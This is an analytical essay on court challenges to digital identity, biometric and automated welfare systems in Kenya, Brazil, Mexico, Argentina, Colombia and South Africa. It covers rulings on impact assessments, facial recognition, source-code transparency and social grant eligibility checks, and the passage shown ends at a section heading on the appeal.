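On 14 October 2021, in *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Judge Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the government to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing the data and issuing the cards. The government had planned to make the number a condition of access to public services from 12 December. Katiba had also asked for an order prohibiting the rollout. Ngaah refused because he did not know whether the rollout was still going on and because the other two orders made a prohibition unnecessary.

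The judge left the register, the number and the fingerprints in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* correctly describes the ruling's effect as temporary.

Another three-judge bench, with Ngaah presiding, had annulled the 2018 Act that created Huduma Namba because the National Assembly had passed it without the Senate. The judges in the first Huduma Namba case had seen no need for the Senate to vote. The government had appealed against the annulment, and Ngaah remarked that the whole effort, including his own judgment, might have no legal consequence.

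The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order for a DPIA. In 2022 three judges refused, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*. They found that the government was already complying and had come to court too late, so there was nothing left to suspend. Their refusal is therefore little evidence of whether Ngaah had read the Act correctly. The Standard put the cost of the project at 10.6 billion shillings, above the 9 billion the government had expected in 2019.

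### Maisha Namba replaces Huduma Namba

In the 2022 election William Ruto's Kenya Kwanza coalition defeated the side Kenyatta had backed, and the new government introduced its own scheme, Maisha Namba (*maisha* is Swahili for "life"). The lawsuit stopped the card rollout in October 2021, but it contributed much less to the end of Huduma Namba, because the government was already doing what the court had asked when the voters replaced it.

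Maisha Namba, the successor system, has a unique number for each person, a "third-generation" national identity card, a digital version of the card and a central population database. It differs from its predecessor mainly in how people enrol. In 2019 officials tried to enrol everyone at once. Under Maisha Namba, newborns get a number, people turning 18 get one with their first identity card, and adults join when they replace a lost card.

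The difference between the Huduma Card and the Maisha Card had large consequences in court. The Huduma Card was an extra document, and adults needed an ordinary identity card to apply for it, so a judge could stop it without leaving anyone worse off than before. The Maisha Card is itself the ordinary identity card, so if a judge stops it, an 18-year-old may get no card at all unless the state goes back to printing the old kind.

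Katiba sued again, and in early December 2023 Justice John Chigiti ordered the government not to register people or issue the cards. Katiba argued that the scheme had no legal basis and that the government had neither done a DPIA nor properly consulted the public (Nation, *High Court puts the brakes on Kindiki's plan to introduce Maisha Namba*). Its lawyer, Dudley Ochiel, accused the interior minister of repeating the mistakes of 2019, when millions of people enrolled for a card that nobody now recognised (Muthoni, 2023, *High Court slams break on Maisha Namba roll-out*).

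The order lasted about 80 days. Haki na Sheria, an organisation that works with marginalised communities in northern Kenya, had filed its own petition against Maisha Namba in another division of the High Court. The ministry's lawyers warned that two judges might reach conflicting decisions. The Star (2024) reported that Chigiti lifted his order on 23 February 2024 and transferred Katiba's case to the constitutional division. The claimants lost their interim protection because two allied groups had sued in separate divisions, not because the court had rejected any of their arguments about the scheme.

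### Eighteen days in the summer of 2024

On 22 July 2024 a government circular announced a mass biometric enrolment campaign. Haki na Sheria went back to court the next day, and on 25 July Justice Lawrence Mugambi halted the number, the card, the digital identity and the database after hearing only one side. He reasoned that "no amount of compensation" could make up for a data breach if a court later found the scheme unconstitutional. Citizen Digital's *High Court stops Maisha Namba rollout* reports that he also thought the scheme would entrench the exclusion of people who already struggled to prove their citizenship.

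The interior ministry asked the judge to reconsider, and on 12 August he set his order aside. One reason was the harm to people waiting for cards. The ministry counted 1,215,095 pending cards on 31 July and said the number was growing by 10,000 a day, according to Viral Tea's *High Court Allows Rollout Of Maisha Namba*. Julius Bitok, the senior civil servant in charge of citizen services, told the court that a long halt would cause some Kenyans to lose job opportunities, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID delivery back on*. Students also risked losing their higher education loans.

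In Kenya an adult without an identity card can't open a bank account or buy a SIM card, and may spend the night at a police checkpoint. The state's best argument against interim orders is that a person kept waiting by a court suffers these things just as much as one kept waiting by a vetting committee, and the claimants had no easy answer to it.

But by the ministry's own figures, the July order caused little of the backlog. At 10,000 applications a day, the six days from 25 to 31 July account for about 60,000 of the 1.2 million pending cards. Chigiti's order might account for another 800,000 if people applied at the same rate that winter, but it had ended five months earlier, and the state had been free to print cards ever since. The remaining 350,000 or so must have other causes. The figures support the claim that a long halt would do serious harm, but not that 18 days had done so.

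Mugambi's other main reason was that, as he held, Katiba's case had already decided whether the rollout could proceed, so he could not reopen the question. This is harder to follow because, according to press accounts, Chigiti had transferred that case for another judge to hear and decide. According to The Eastleigh Voice's *Court lifts order barring issuance of Maisha cards*, Mugambi also said that his July order had rested on inaccurate facts.

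The petition continued after the ruling. The petitioners want the court to prohibit the rollout until the scheme complies with the constitution, and in particular until it stops excluding marginalised communities. Privacy International gave expert evidence in June 2024 on biometrics, data breaches and the tendency of identity systems to acquire new uses. Neither the press coverage nor Privacy International's *Haki na Sheria v Maisha Namba* records a final judgment, so the case appears to be still pending three years after it began.

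### How many cards

Meanwhile, officials have issued the cards quickly. The Star's *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation* (2026) reports 4.1 million cards for new applicants over two and a half years, and 1.5 million cards of all kinds between January and May 2026. It also gives a total of 34.9 million, which probably includes older cards because the state could not have printed nearly that many at this pace.

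The same article gives evidence in the state's favour on access as well as speed. Officials now use 600 mobile kits to take biometrics, and are sending teams to Marsabit, Kwale and other counties where people have long struggled to get papers. A new applicant in Nairobi usually waits no more than ten days. But 520,000 finished cards lay uncollected in government offices in June 2026, up from 460,000 in March. The ministry thinks many applicants may not know their cards are ready, and planned to text them. Thiong’o warned in *Why 600,000 Kenyans risk being locked out of 2027 elections* that these people might be unable to vote in the 2027 general election.

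The Maisha Namba number is also reaching people who have never applied for a card. The government planned to extend electronic birth notification to the hospitals in its public health insurance scheme by December 2026 and to link it to the number (Macdonald, 2026, *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals*). If the constitutional court rules against the identity scheme, it will have to deal, as the Indian judges did in 2018, with millions of people already enrolled and an identity card that has no ready substitute.

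### What the missing document was worth

Katiba's 2021 win took little work by the standards of constitutional litigation. Katiba only had to show that the law required a document and that the government had not produced it. It did not have to prove anything about error rates or encryption, and the case needed no experts on matching software, unlike the first Huduma Namba case. The judge decided on written submissions.

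The win delayed the scheme. The order took away the cards' legal basis two months before Kenyans would have needed the number for public services, and the government was still working through the assessment in the year it lost power. It is unclear how much the delay affected the outcome, because the new president might have dropped his predecessor's flagship scheme anyway.

It also gave campaigners an argument they could reuse. The Katiba Institute cited the lack of a DPIA among its grounds when it stopped Maisha Namba in December 2023, and later made the same argument against Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises.

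The order required the government to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but not to publish it. Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time* reports that in 2024 rights groups were still complaining, in a letter to the government, that Maisha Namba had no public DPIA. An unpublished assessment may improve the engineers' work, but a Nubian applicant can't use it to find out whether anyone considered her case.

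The 2021 order also did not limit what the state could build, whereas the 2020 judgment had at least taken DNA and GPS coordinates out of the scheme. The ministry could fix the missing assessment by writing a competent one, and still keep the central database, the single number and the fingerprints. Section 31 does require the ministry to address necessity and proportionality, so claimants could challenge an assessment that treats these carelessly. Ngaah did not have to decide how good an assessment must be, because none was before the court in 2021.

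### Citizens on the refugee list

Haki na Sheria achieved more with a case about a different database. In 1991 and 1992, as Somalis fled civil war and drought, Kenya opened large refugee camps near the Somali border. The drought hit Kenyan Somalis too, and some families registered their children as refugees to get food or medicine. One man told Human Rights Watch (2025) that his parents took him to a camp when he was eight, after their 50 cows had died. An estimated 40,000 Kenyans ended up on the refugee list this way.

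They found out when they turned 18 and applied for identity cards. Officials check every applicant's fingerprints against the refugee records and refuse anyone who appears there. The families in the Telangana ration case lost their cards because software confused them with strangers. In Kenya, the software correctly matched the applicant to the child in the camp, but officials wrongly concluded that this person could not be Kenyan. A better scanner or a stricter matching threshold would not have helped, and the refugee database had no procedure for removing a name.

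Those affected lived for years without papers. One man completed a course in information technology but could not graduate, because he needed an identity card to hire the gown. Another had to turn down a full engineering scholarship in Turkey for lack of a passport.

Haki na Sheria and three of these young people sued in Garissa, in north-eastern Kenya, in August 2021. According to the petition, vetting committees had confirmed 14,762 people in Garissa and 4,952 in Wajir as citizens, but their names were still on the refugee list. One petitioner, Sahal Abdi Amin, was eight when his uncle registered him. Officials refused him a card even though he had a birth certificate and a clearance letter.

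The state replied that the families had caused the problem by lying, and so had come to court "with dirty hands". It also said that vetting was continuing and that the public had an interest in accurate records. Accurate records do matter, because a refugee who obtained a Kenyan card this way could vote, but that can't justify refusing cards to people whom the state's own committees had cleared.

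In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), Justice J. N. Onyiego of the High Court of Kenya held on 21 January 2025 that a citizen by birth does not lose citizenship by registering as a refugee. He found that the families had registered out of desperation because the state had failed to provide food and health care. He also held that the unexplained delay breached the constitutional right to prompt and fair administrative action. The data protection argument that had won for Katiba in 2021 failed. The petitioners complained that the agencies had shared refugee data without consent or any assessment of the risks, but the judge held that they had not proved a specific breach.

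The orders were much more concrete than Ngaah's. Officials had 60 days to remove every cleared citizen from the refugee list and to give identity documents to the two petitioners who had proved their clearance. For people still waiting, the judge declined to declare them citizens without vetting. He ordered the government to set up or revive the committees within 60 days, start vetting within six months and then file a progress report in court. The petitioners had not asked for compensation for the lost years, and he awarded none.

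The 60 days ended on 22 March 2025. Human Rights Watch published its account on 26 February, too early to show whether officials met the deadline. The account quotes a 34-year-old man who had recently received his card and said he was no longer seen as a guest in Kenya. Some people had received cards as early as January 2022, while the case was still pending, so a new card does not by itself prove that the state obeyed the order. The progress report that the government owed the court in July 2025 would be better evidence.

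## 2020 to 2026: biometrics and source code in Latin American courts

Haki na Sheria waited nearly three and a half years for a judgment from one judge in Garissa, Kenya. In Brazil and Mexico, by contrast, certain public bodies, political parties or legislators can challenge a law directly in the highest court, which can strike it down nationwide. Between 2020 and 2022, such claimants stopped two schemes to collect phone users' data before either had begun. In Argentina and Colombia, activists and a private citizen had to start in lower courts, over software that the state had already put into use.

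### Brazil: every phone customer's details for one survey

Brazil's statistics agency, IBGE, measures unemployment by interviewing households, and in early 2020 the pandemic kept its interviewers at home. On 17 April President Jair Bolsonaro issued Provisional Measure 954, a decree that takes effect immediately as law but lapses unless Congress approves it. The measure ordered phone companies to give IBGE every customer's name, address and phone number for the survey, according to Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site. The companies had about 226 million customers.

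The national bar association and four political parties challenged the decree in five suits before the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's highest court, which combined them. The bar's suit was ADI 6387. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the decree a week after it appeared, and on 7 May ten of the eleven judges confirmed her interim order.

The government needed to know how many people had lost their jobs so that it could plan emergency support. But IBGE's survey covers about 211,000 households a quarter, roughly one for every thousand customers on the list, and the decree did not explain why the agency needed everyone else's details. The decree also contained no technical safeguards against leaks, and it required IBGE to publish an impact assessment only after using the data, whereas Kenya requires one beforehand. A less intrusive method was available, since in May 2020 IBGE started a phone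 survey using numbers it already held from earlier interviews.

Brazil's constitution already protected private life and the secrecy of communications, but a name and a phone number are neither intimate nor secret. The ruling matters beyond this case because the judges treated the protection of personal data as a fundamental right of its own, so the state has to justify collecting even ordinary details. In February 2022 Congress wrote this right into the constitution through Amendment 115. Justice Gilmar Mendes has cited the amendment and the five suits as reasons to review older laws more strictly. A 2026 vote at the STF still lists ADI 6387 among the rulings that recognised the right before the amendment did.

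The decree lapsed in August 2020 without a vote in Congress. Courts have since used the right more often to set conditions on data use than to prohibit it. In the STF's *Voto ADI 6649 e ADPF 695* (2022), Mendes relied on ADI 6387 in a case about data sharing between government agencies. The court let the sharing continue, provided that agencies state a specific purpose and take only the data they need for it.

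### Mexico: fingerprints to keep a phone line

In April 2021 Mexico's Congress created PANAUT, a national register of mobile phone users. Users would have to give their name, nationality, identity number and biometrics, according to the Supreme Court's *Comunicado de prensa 137/2022* (2022). The court's plain-language account, *Padrón de personas usuarias de telefonía celular (PANAUT)* (2025), mentions fingerprints and facial recognition, and says people could not use their phone line without registering.

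The government wanted to stop criminals from using anonymous prepaid phones for extortion and kidnapping. Police struggle to trace threatening calls from unregistered numbers. But an extortionist can use a stolen phone or a line in someone else's name, and the register would then lead police to the wrong person. An earlier phone register, started in 2009, lasted only about three years.

INAI (the independent institute for transparency and data protection), a group of opposition senators and the telecoms regulator each went directly to the Supreme Court, according to a letter from the digital rights group R3D and its allies (2022). INAI argued that the data, taken together, would amount to an X-ray of each person (the court's *Sentencia AI 82/2021*, 2025).

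The judges struck down the whole register by nine votes on 26 April 2022, according to Justice Ríos Farjat's *Voto particular*. Eight of the eleven judges had to agree for the ruling to apply to everyone. The court accepted that the state may fight crime, but found the intrusion on privacy unreasonable. According to El Cronista's *Adiós padrón de usuarios de telefonía móvil*, the register would have concentrated sensitive data on millions of people without adequate security or any assurance that it would reduce crime.

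The judges also had to choose between removing the biometrics and cancelling the whole register. They treated the register as one system, as Chief Justice Zaldívar explains in *Voto concurrente*, so they cancelled all of it. The Kenyan judges had removed only DNA and GPS coordinates from Huduma Namba.

### The 2025 laws

In July 2025 Mexico passed two laws that together do much of what PANAUT would have done. One adds fingerprints and a photograph to the CURP, each resident's population code, and makes it a compulsory identity document. The other requires phone companies to link each line to an identified person. Phone registration took effect on 9 January 2026, and El Cronista notes that it collects no biometrics.

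The new design answers part of the 2022 ruling, since phone companies will not hold anyone's fingerprints. The biometric code also has a stronger justification than PANAUT had. Congress adopted it in a package on disappeared people, who number more than 100,000 in Mexico, and fingerprints can help identify bodies. But phone lines are now linked to population codes, which are linked to fingerprints, so an official with access to both databases could reconstruct the link that the Supreme Court had refused to allow. PANAUT's opponents could challenge the combination in a single case, whereas the government can now defend the two laws separately, one as creating an identity document and the other as creating a list of phone owners.

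Suing has also become harder. Congress abolished INAI, and a government ministry took over its work in 2025. Congress also replaced the telecoms regulator. Legislators can still challenge a law at the Supreme Court if 33% of the members of either house sign, but the opposition parties fell short of that share in both houses after the 2024 election. The national human rights commission kept its power to sue. Individuals can file an *amparo*, a suit asking a judge to protect a constitutional right, but since a constitutional amendment of September 2024, the judgment protects only the people who brought the case. A student who won an amparo against the biometric code could keep her own fingerprints out of it, but the law would still bind everyone else.

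### Buenos Aires: live facial recognition

In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began scanning faces in public places with its Fugitive Facial Recognition System. The software compared the faces of people passing certain cameras with photographs of people on CONARC, the national list of outstanding arrest warrants. If it found a match, it raised an alarm and police went to detain the person, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*.

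ODIA, a group of activists who work on computer law, sued in December 2020. In *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), a city administrative court records the group's arguments that the city went from publishing the tender documents to running the system in 22 days and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. The group also argued that the warrant list contained errors and that some entries had no identity number. Two residents joined the case because they walked the city's streets every day, and CELS, a human rights organisation, also joined.

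City officials had repeatedly claimed accuracy of between 92% and 100%. ODIA calculated 53.87% by dividing the 1,648 people police had brought before the courts by 3,059 alerts. That calculation is unsound because the alerts run only to 15 August 2019 and the detentions to 30 October. Including the later alerts would lower the percentage. The detentions are more informative. According to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023), 141 of the 1,648 people had no warrant against them, so police had stopped about one in twelve by mistake.

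Judge Roberto Gallardo then ordered an inspection of the police monitoring centre and asked RENAPER, the national identity register, what data the city had requested. The city's agreement with RENAPER required it to destroy the data, with a RENAPER representative present, once it no longer needed them, according to the federal prosecutors' *Expte. 228/22* (2023).

The city had sent RENAPER more than nine million queries between April 2019 and March 2022, while the list of fugitives held only tens of thousands of names. Even if the list had 50,000 names, that would be about 180 queries for each. Officials can look up the same person repeatedly, and police may have had other reasons to check an identity, but searches for fugitives alone cannot plausibly explain the total. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reports that officials had obtained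 biometric data on millions of people whom nobody was looking for, including politicians, trade unionists, judges and journalists.

Canal Abierto reports that investigators also found the system had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. This is stronger evidence of misuse than the queries because it concerns the facial recognition software itself. Searching for more people also produces more false alarms.

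On 11 April 2022 Gallardo suspended the system and sent the airport police to seize the data for forensic examination. In his interim order (Juzgado de 1ª Instancia, Buenos Aires, 2022), he reasoned that a suspension would not harm the public interest because the system was already switched off, while restarting it could seriously harm people's rights. In July the city's top court removed Gallardo from the case and allowed the city's appeal against his order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022).

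His replacement, Elena Liberatori, ruled for the claimants in September 2022. She held that the city had introduced the system without the safeguards its own law required, and that it could operate only once the oversight bodies existed and worked properly, according to the law firm Marval's *Buenos Aires Face Recognition System Declared Unconstitutional* (2022). Her ruling did not prohibit facial recognition as such. In April 2023 the appeal court upheld the ruling and barred a restart until the city had met a series of requirements, according to CELS's statement *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023).

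In February 2024 a court kept Buenos Aires's facial recognition system suspended because the parties could not agree on how to audit it, and told the city and the campaigners to work out a framework and a budget, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The system was still suspended at the end of December 2025, but several provinces were introducing similar ones, Brodersen (2025) reports in *Reconocimiento facial*. The ruling covers only the capital. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) describes how the national government has also expanded mass surveillance.

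### Colombia: the code of a pandemic app

Colombia's government launched CoronApp in 2020 to track Covid-19, and people had downloaded it about 13.5 million times by December. Users entered their names, identity numbers, symptoms, contacts with sick people and ethnic origin. In August 2020, Juan Carlos Upegui, a private citizen, asked the state's digital agency for the app's source code and a record of every change to it. He did not ask for personal data.

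The agency refused, saying that publication would put users' data at risk, that the app was unfinished, and that the national health institute owned the copyright. Upegui filed a *tutela*, a fast-track suit that anyone in Colombia can bring to protect a fundamental right. Two courts rejected it, partly because the matter was technical and called for caution. On 26 February 2025, three judges of the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in *Sentencia T-067/25*.

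They held that source code used by the state is in principle public information. The transparency law of 2014 allows an agency to withhold public information only if it proves four things:

1. Secrecy serves a legitimate aim under the constitution or a statute.
2. The information falls under one of the exceptions that the transparency law lists.
3. Disclosure would cause a harm that is present, probable and specific.
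4. The harm would outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

Any doubt counts in favour of disclosure. The digital agency met only the first condition, since privacy, public health and copyright are all legitimate interests. It had not named a legal exception, which was enough for Upegui to win, but the judges still tested each of the agency's reasons.

The list of exceptions includes trade secrets but not copyright. The Android version also derived from free software, and lawyers and engineers told the court that the software's licence required the state to share its modified code. The public health exception applies only where a law expressly forbids disclosure, and no law did.

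The remaining argument for secrecy was privacy. The judges pointed out that the code and the users' data are separate, and that a well-built app keeps the data in an encrypted database with its own passwords. The agency feared that criminals would copy the app to trick people into giving up their details, but an expert witness said they could do so without the code. The agency itself had told the court that developers could protect the data even if the code were published. It had also proposed keeping the code secret until a final version existed, but it kept updating the app, so the code would have stayed secret indefinitely.

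The judges did not require agencies to publish all state code. They said a meaningful explanation of how the system works may be better where publication would threaten national security or expose trade secrets. They also suggested intermediate options, such as removing passwords from the code, making the recipient promise not to use it commercially, or having outsiders audit it. They defined algorithmic transparency as enough information for people to know how a system operates and to assess its performance. Outsiders must be able to examine the system, and the people affected must be able to understand in plain language how it reached a result.

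This reasoning would help only partly in a case like Telangana's, where the state cited a private company's rights over the code. A Colombian agency could cite a company's trade secrets, but it would have to prove the harm and would still owe the public an explanation.

The judges gave the health ministry 15 working days to hand over the code and its full history. It is unclear whether the ministry did so. By then the app had been withdrawn, so the code could show only how the state had treated people's data in the past. The court was partly responsible for the delay, since the reporting judge had filed a draft ruling in March 2022.

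### What the Colombian state published next

The same judgment ordered general guidelines within six months. On 30 September 2025 the inspector general and the ombudsman issued them as the *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025). Public bodies must now list on their websites every AI or automated decision system they use, who built it, what kinds of data it uses and how to object to a decision. If a system allocates benefits, predicts fraud or profiles people, the agency must also analyse its impact before using it, then publish the main findings, the factors the system considers and the arrangements for human review. A family refused food because of someone else's car, as in Telangana, could use this information to challenge the decision.

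The directive is weaker on source code. Agencies decide case by case whether to release the code on request or provide a meaningful explanation instead. An agency that prefers secrecy will usually choose the explanation, and a citizen who finds that explanation inadequate may have to go back to court. Public bodies must also complete a yearly survey of their systems, with results due each March. Even an incomplete survey would give litigants a public record of which systems exist, which claimants in Telangana and Nairobi lacked.

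### Who could sue

| Case | Who sued | Court where the case began | Time to the main ruling | State of the system by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, ADI 6387 | Bar association and political parties | Highest court | About three weeks | Not started |
| Mexico, PANAUT | INAI and senators | Highest court | About a year | Not started |
| Buenos Aires, facial recognition | ODIA, CELS and two residents | City court | 21 months, and seven more on appeal | Switched off after use |
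| Colombia, CoronApp | One citizen | Administrative court in Bogotá | More than four years | Withdrawn |

Direct access to the top court let claimants challenge the text of a law before it harmed anyone, which made it possible to stop a scheme early. It also left these cases dependent on institutions that a government may weaken, as happened in Mexico.

Individuals and campaign groups do not depend on a seat in Congress, but they can face disputes over their right to sue. In Buenos Aires the first judge rejected ODIA's suit, and the appeal court did not recognise the group's right to bring the case until August 2021, according to Derechos Digitales' *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0*. The city still argued in 2022 that the claimants had no special interest at stake. Upegui avoided this problem because everyone has a right to public information, so he only had to show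 that he had asked for it and the agency had refused.

Another group of Colombians, led by the politician Juanita Goebertus, had sued to make the state delete CoronApp users' data. The Constitutional Court ruled in *Sentencia T-143/22* (2022) that this claim was inadmissible because they had not first asked the authorities to delete the data.

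## 2017 to 2026: automated checks on South African social grants

None of the Latin American systems was running when a court gave its main ruling on it. South African judges have had to rule on systems that people rely on every month for money to buy food, so stopping them suddenly would hurt the people who sued.

In early 2017 about 17 million grants a month still depended on a R10 billion contract that the Constitutional Court had declared invalid but allowed to run. The state's grants agency, SASSA, had awarded the contract to a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, in 2012 after an unlawful tender. The judges supervised SASSA until late 2015, when it promised to take over the payments by April 2017. It did not, and told the court so only weeks before the contract was due to end.

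Black Sash, a human rights organisation founded in 1955 by women opposed to apartheid, took the matter directly to the Constitutional Court. On 17 March 2017 the judges suspended the declaration of invalidity for another 12 months and ordered the agency and the company to keep paying on the same terms. They also resumed their supervision, requiring the agency and the social development minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to report every three months, and brought in the state auditor and independent experts to check the reports. In 2018 they made Dlamini pay a fifth of the legal costs personally.

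The order also protected beneficiaries' data. The company held their fingerprints and account details, and its parent group had used such data to market loans and other financial products to them. The judges required that the data stay private and be used only to pay grants, and they barred anyone from inviting beneficiaries to "opt in" to marketing. Data protection law usually lets a company use data if the person agrees, but the judges had good reason to rule that out, because people queuing for their only income cannot easily refuse.

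After another six-month extension, the company's contract ended on 30 September 2018 and the Post Office took over. The South African order included deadlines and outside experts, unlike the Indian order in the Telangana ration case, which had no deadline and left the state to check its own work. It protected people who already had grants, but the next dispute was about who could get one.

### How the relief grant's checks work

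The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in May 2020 for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59, who could get no other grant unless they were disabled or caring for a child. It paid R350 a month, and has paid R370 (about 23 US dollars) since April 2024. In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to the ordinary Social Assistance Act, dropped the requirement to be unemployed and rewrote the rules. The process works as follows, according to Judge Leonard Twala's High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025):

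1. The person applies online. The form asks how they usually get basic necessities and how much money they received last month, including gifts.
2. Software looks the person up in government databases, including the population register and the records for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. An entry that suggests income or other support counts against them.
3. The agency checks with banks how much money reached the person's account that month. Anything above R624 means a refusal, whatever the money was for. If the bank and the databases disagree, the bank result prevails.
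4. A person who is refused has 90 days to appeal to a tribunal, also online, but may not submit any evidence that was not in the application.

The agency repeats the checks every month. The regulations call steps 2 and 3 a "proxy means test", although the software looks up income instead of estimating it.

A mother without a job who receives R400 in maintenance for her child and R250 from her sister for food would get nothing, because the bank check counts all R650. If her sister sent no money the next month, she would qualify. A man who earns R3,000 in cash and never deposits it would pass the check every time.

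In a further check, software uses data from banks and other companies to flag some applicants as possible fraudsters, and blocks their grants until they pass a face scan. For the scan, they need a phone that receives the agency's text message, a camera, an internet connection and a newer type of identity card, which costs R180. According to the Universal Basic Income Coalition, which campaigns for a larger grant, the agency flagged about two million people in January 2025, then took the face-scan platform offline without warning, so they could not unblock their grants (*The consequences of National Treasury's new conditions for social grants*, 2025).

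### Sixteen million applicants, not recipients

Approvals for the grant fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, a drop of nearly half. Accounts of the case often say that the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance, which later joined the case, gives these figures. Twala also wrote at one point that more than 16 million people had benefited. But about 16 million is the number who applied in March 2022, according to the judgment's detailed figures and the claimants' lawyers at the Socio-Economic Rights Institute, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*.

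Gaffley attributes the drop in approvals to the updated digital process. This is only partly convincing, because applications fell just as steeply, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and the state approved 69% of them in both months. The automated checks can refuse only people who apply. In April 2022 everyone had to apply again, online only, and the government had cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Any of these changes could have kept people from applying.

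Black Sash sued over the reduced income limit that June. The government agreed to a settlement, later made an order of court, that raised the limit to R624, then the official food poverty line, the monthly cost of enough food to survive. Applications recovered to about 14 million in March 2023, but the state approved only 8.3 million of them, or 59%.

The Department of Social Development estimated in 2022 that 18.3 million working-age adults had less than R624 a month. On that estimate, at least 10 million eligible people went without the grant in March 2023, including at least 4.3 million who did not apply.

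### What the error rates measure

In court, the claimants' lawyers said that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). They also cited a similar figure, 35%, from a 2021 report on social policy by SALDRU, a South African research unit, and a team at the Treasury itself. The team learned from officials that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Because South Africans often move in and out of work, the team inferred that the system was falsely rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants.

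That figure is an estimate based on the age of the data, and nobody had checked the individual refusals. It also predates the April 2022 rules. But the Treasury can hardly dismiss it as a campaigners' calculation, and it has not produced a better figure.

Of about a million appeals a month, 99% fail. This rate doesn't show whether the first decisions were right, because the tribunal rechecks the same databases and cannot look at new evidence, so it will confirm wrong refusals as readily as correct ones. The rate therefore supports neither the claimants' advocate, Jason Brickhill, who called it a "massive red flag", nor the argument the state could make that the first decisions were right.

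Campaigners also say that nine in ten exclusions are wrong. This figure comes from a survey of 900 people who had missed out on the grant, all below an official poverty line. The survey left out better-off people whom the checks had correctly refused, so the rate among all refusals must be lower. The Universal Basic Income Coalition says that bank checks cause 80% of exclusions and that 76% of bank refusals are wrong. If both figures are correct, at least 19% of exclusions are right, so the nine-in-ten figure cannot describe the same group.

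The survey's database results come from small samples but are easier to interpret. Thirteen people had lost the grant on the grounds that they received student aid, but none of them was receiving any. Of 19 people refused because they were registered for unemployment insurance, nine were not receiving payments above the limit.

### Social security, equality and rationality

The Institute for Economic Justice, an economic policy think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises people who depend on grants, sued in July 2023. They filed statements from 79 applicants. One applicant, whom the coalition quotes anonymously, lost the grant over a supposed government income despite not having worked for the government since 2014. The Minister of Finance joined the case and ran most of the defence.

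The claimants relied first on section 27 of the constitution, which gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance. The state must achieve this right progressively, "within its available resources". The claimants accepted that the state may make gradual progress, but argued that it may not block people who meet its own criteria or let the grant lose value year after year.

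Their equality argument compared SRD applicants with people applying for a pension or child grant, who can go to a SASSA office for help from staff. Only SRD applicants, among the poorest people in the country, had to apply online.

The claimants argued that the checks were irrational because they did not serve the purpose for which the law allowed them. A judge may not strike down a measure on this ground merely because a better one exists. But the purpose was to find out who lacked the means to live, and a check that counts a loan as income works against it. The claimants also alleged a hidden purpose, saying the department had openly admitted that the barriers kept the number of recipients within the Treasury's budget.

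The Treasury replied that any scheme that hands out public money needs safeguards, especially one this large. It called the bank check the most reliable test of income available and said a wider appeal process could correct mistakes. The department said applicants without smartphones could borrow one from relatives or, in rural areas, from their chief.

On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled for the claimants on almost everything. He agreed with the government that safeguards were necessary, and he found nothing wrong with the questions on the form. But both sides had accepted that the databases were out of date, and the state had not answered the applicants' statements. He called it "absurd" to expect poor people to keep the government's records current. He also rejected the bank check because it took no account of why money had arrived. SASSA had called the check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

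Twala also found that the state used the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. Such a purpose is harder to establish than irrationality, since officials may keep a bad test because they have no other. His conclusion that the checks were unlawful did not depend on this finding.

The judge's equality reasoning only compared grants with one another. Comparing women with men could have strengthened it. According to the Universal Basic Income Coalition, women are 16.5% more likely than men to lose the grant through bank checks, since they more often receive child maintenance or share an account with relatives. He also did not use the section of South Africa's data protection law that restricts decisions made solely by machine.

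### What the High Court ordered

The main orders were these:

- SASSA must also accept applications at its offices.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments. "Financial support" means regular money that the applicant has a legal right to receive. A gift from a sister is neither.
- The rules providing for database and bank checks are invalid.
- People may submit new evidence when they appeal.
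- The state may not withhold approved grants because the year's budget has run out. SASSA must find out why it fails to pay 10% to 15% of approved applicants each month, and produce a plan within four months.
- The R370 grant and the R624 limit are both unconstitutional. The minister must produce a plan within four months to raise them over time, taking account of inflation and the poverty lines.

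The claimants could return to the same case if either plan fell short. This arrangement resembles a structural interdict, and the government had not opposed it in principle. The government had asked for about two years, but Twala thought this too long for people who do not know where their next meal will come from.

The judge was less careful about what would replace the checks. He had agreed that the scheme needed protection against abuse, but he declared both sets of checks invalid immediately, leaving only the applicant's own declaration and answers to the questionnaire. The claimants had proposed that SASSA ignore the results of the bank checks until it had repaired them to the court's satisfaction, reporting on its progress. That order would have given SASSA a way to restore a lawful bank check, and suspending the invalidity of the database checks for a few months would have done the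 same for them.

### The appeal

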